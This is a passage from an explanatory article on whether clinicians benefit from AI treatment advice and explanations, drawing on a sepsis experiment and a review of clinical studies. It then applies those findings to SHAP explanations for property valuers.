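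### When the advice is wrong

None of these medical experiments could measure whether doctors followed good advice and rejected bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) could measure this, because five specialists had first rated every possible treatment for each patient. The experiment had no SHAP arm, but it shows how well professionals can use a plain recommendation that is often wrong.

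The researchers deliberately chose six difficult cases. In a separate analysis of 6,928 patient records, their AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage shrank or disappeared for patients with many abnormal results or several very different treatment options. The 228 doctors in the experiment received one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without help.

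| Advice | Doctors chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a single recommendation did far better than the AI they consulted, but they would have beaten it unaided too. The unaided score of 47.1% is a fairer baseline, and the nine-point improvement over it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077).

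The treatments formed a grid, with amounts of fluid along one side and amounts of vasopressor along the other. When the AI's recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a neighbouring square, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the amount of vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be among the best-rated treatments than plans further away. A measure that records only whether a doctor accepted the advice would count these decisions as rejections. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreement with the AI made doctors reconsider the case. But the success of the neighbouring plans also depends on where the best-rated treatments happened to lie in just six cases.

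Doctors were also more likely to choose the exact plan the AI recommended, doing so 27% of the time compared with 8% when they had no advice. The increase was not significantly smaller for poor recommendations. The doctors had no explanation that might have helped them tell good recommendations from poor ones.

Evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Differences in the quality of the AI's advice partly explain these mixed results. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice. In three, they worsened performance when the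 AI was wrong, because clinicians became more likely to accept its mistakes. If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, whether it appears to help or harm will depend on how often the AI in the study is right.

The studies also tested different kinds of explanation. In the review, explanations of a particular case had more effect than general descriptions of the model. But even a chart for one patient usually shows only which measurements mattered. A doctor would expect a colleague to explain why low blood pressure should be treated with more fluid in this patient and a vasopressor in another.

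Null results may also occur because doctors already follow the AI as much as they are willing to. Nagendran and colleagues mention this possibility for their own experiment. It fits the Vienna results poorly, because those doctors moved only about a third of the way toward the AI's advice on average.

### Experts and novices

Experience does not reliably predict which clinicians benefit from an AI. Jackson and colleagues found 17 studies that compared the gains of experts and less expert clinicians. Nine reported similar gains, six reported larger gains for non-experts and two reported larger gains for experts. Experts followed the AI less often in four studies, while seven others found no clear relationship between expertise and following the AI. Experts differed most consistently in their attitudes, trusting the AI less or finding it less helpful in four of five studies.

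Counting studies in this way is crude, because a small study can miss a real difference, and "expert" may mean a specialist in one study and any fully qualified doctor in another. The two experiments described above, on sepsis and triage, do little to settle whether experience affects how closely doctors follow AI advice. In Vienna, the median weight of advice was 0.37 for residents and 0.25 for fully qualified doctors, but the difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues report no association between experience and adherence to the AI. Their figures show one for vasopressors (p = 0.047), with more experienced doctors slightly closer to the AI's dose, but the correlation of −0.086 is too weak to matter in practice.

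Experts can use advice well and still gain less from it than novices do. Suppose a model's typical error on a flat is 40,000 euros, a novice's is 60,000 and an experienced valuer's is 30,000, and that the errors are unrelated. By the formula in the first section, the novice should give the model a weight of 0.69 and the valuer a weight of 0.36. If both do so, the novice's typical error falls by about 27,000 euros and the valuer's by only 6,000.

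Expertise seems more useful for catching mistakes. In two of the reviewed studies, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Explanations may help them do this, but the evidence is limited. In one study, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, while non-experts did not. In another, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

### What carries over to pricing

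Based on the fraud experiments, any test of SHAP in valuation could easily include an arm with sham explanations. Some valuers would see the correct SHAP values for a flat, and others would see values from a different flat. If both groups set equally good prices, the content of the explanation is not helping them. If valuers adjust their prices towards the false values as readily as towards the true ones, the likely cause is anchoring, which the German experiment could not rule out.

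A company should also decide in advance which pricing mistakes cost it most. For a mortgage lender, a valuation that is too high can be worse than one that is too low, because the property may not cover the loan. Suppose each euro of overvaluation costs the lender three times as much as a euro of undervaluation. If an explanation reduced undervaluation by an average of 2,000 euros per flat and increased overvaluation by 1,000, the average error would fall by 1,000 euros but the lender would be worse off. Similarly, more accurate decisions did little for the retailer's revenue.

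The ten seconds of reading hardly matter to a valuer who spends hours on a property, but they could add up for someone who checks hundreds of automated valuations a day, especially if the explanation does not improve the checks.

The lack of benefit for fraud analysts is harder to apply to property valuers, because the analysts worked from much the same record as the model. When they escalated a payment, a senior colleague could phone the customer and learn something that wasn't in the data. A valuer who has walked through the flat is more like that senior colleague, and neither experiment showed SHAP values to the senior analysts.
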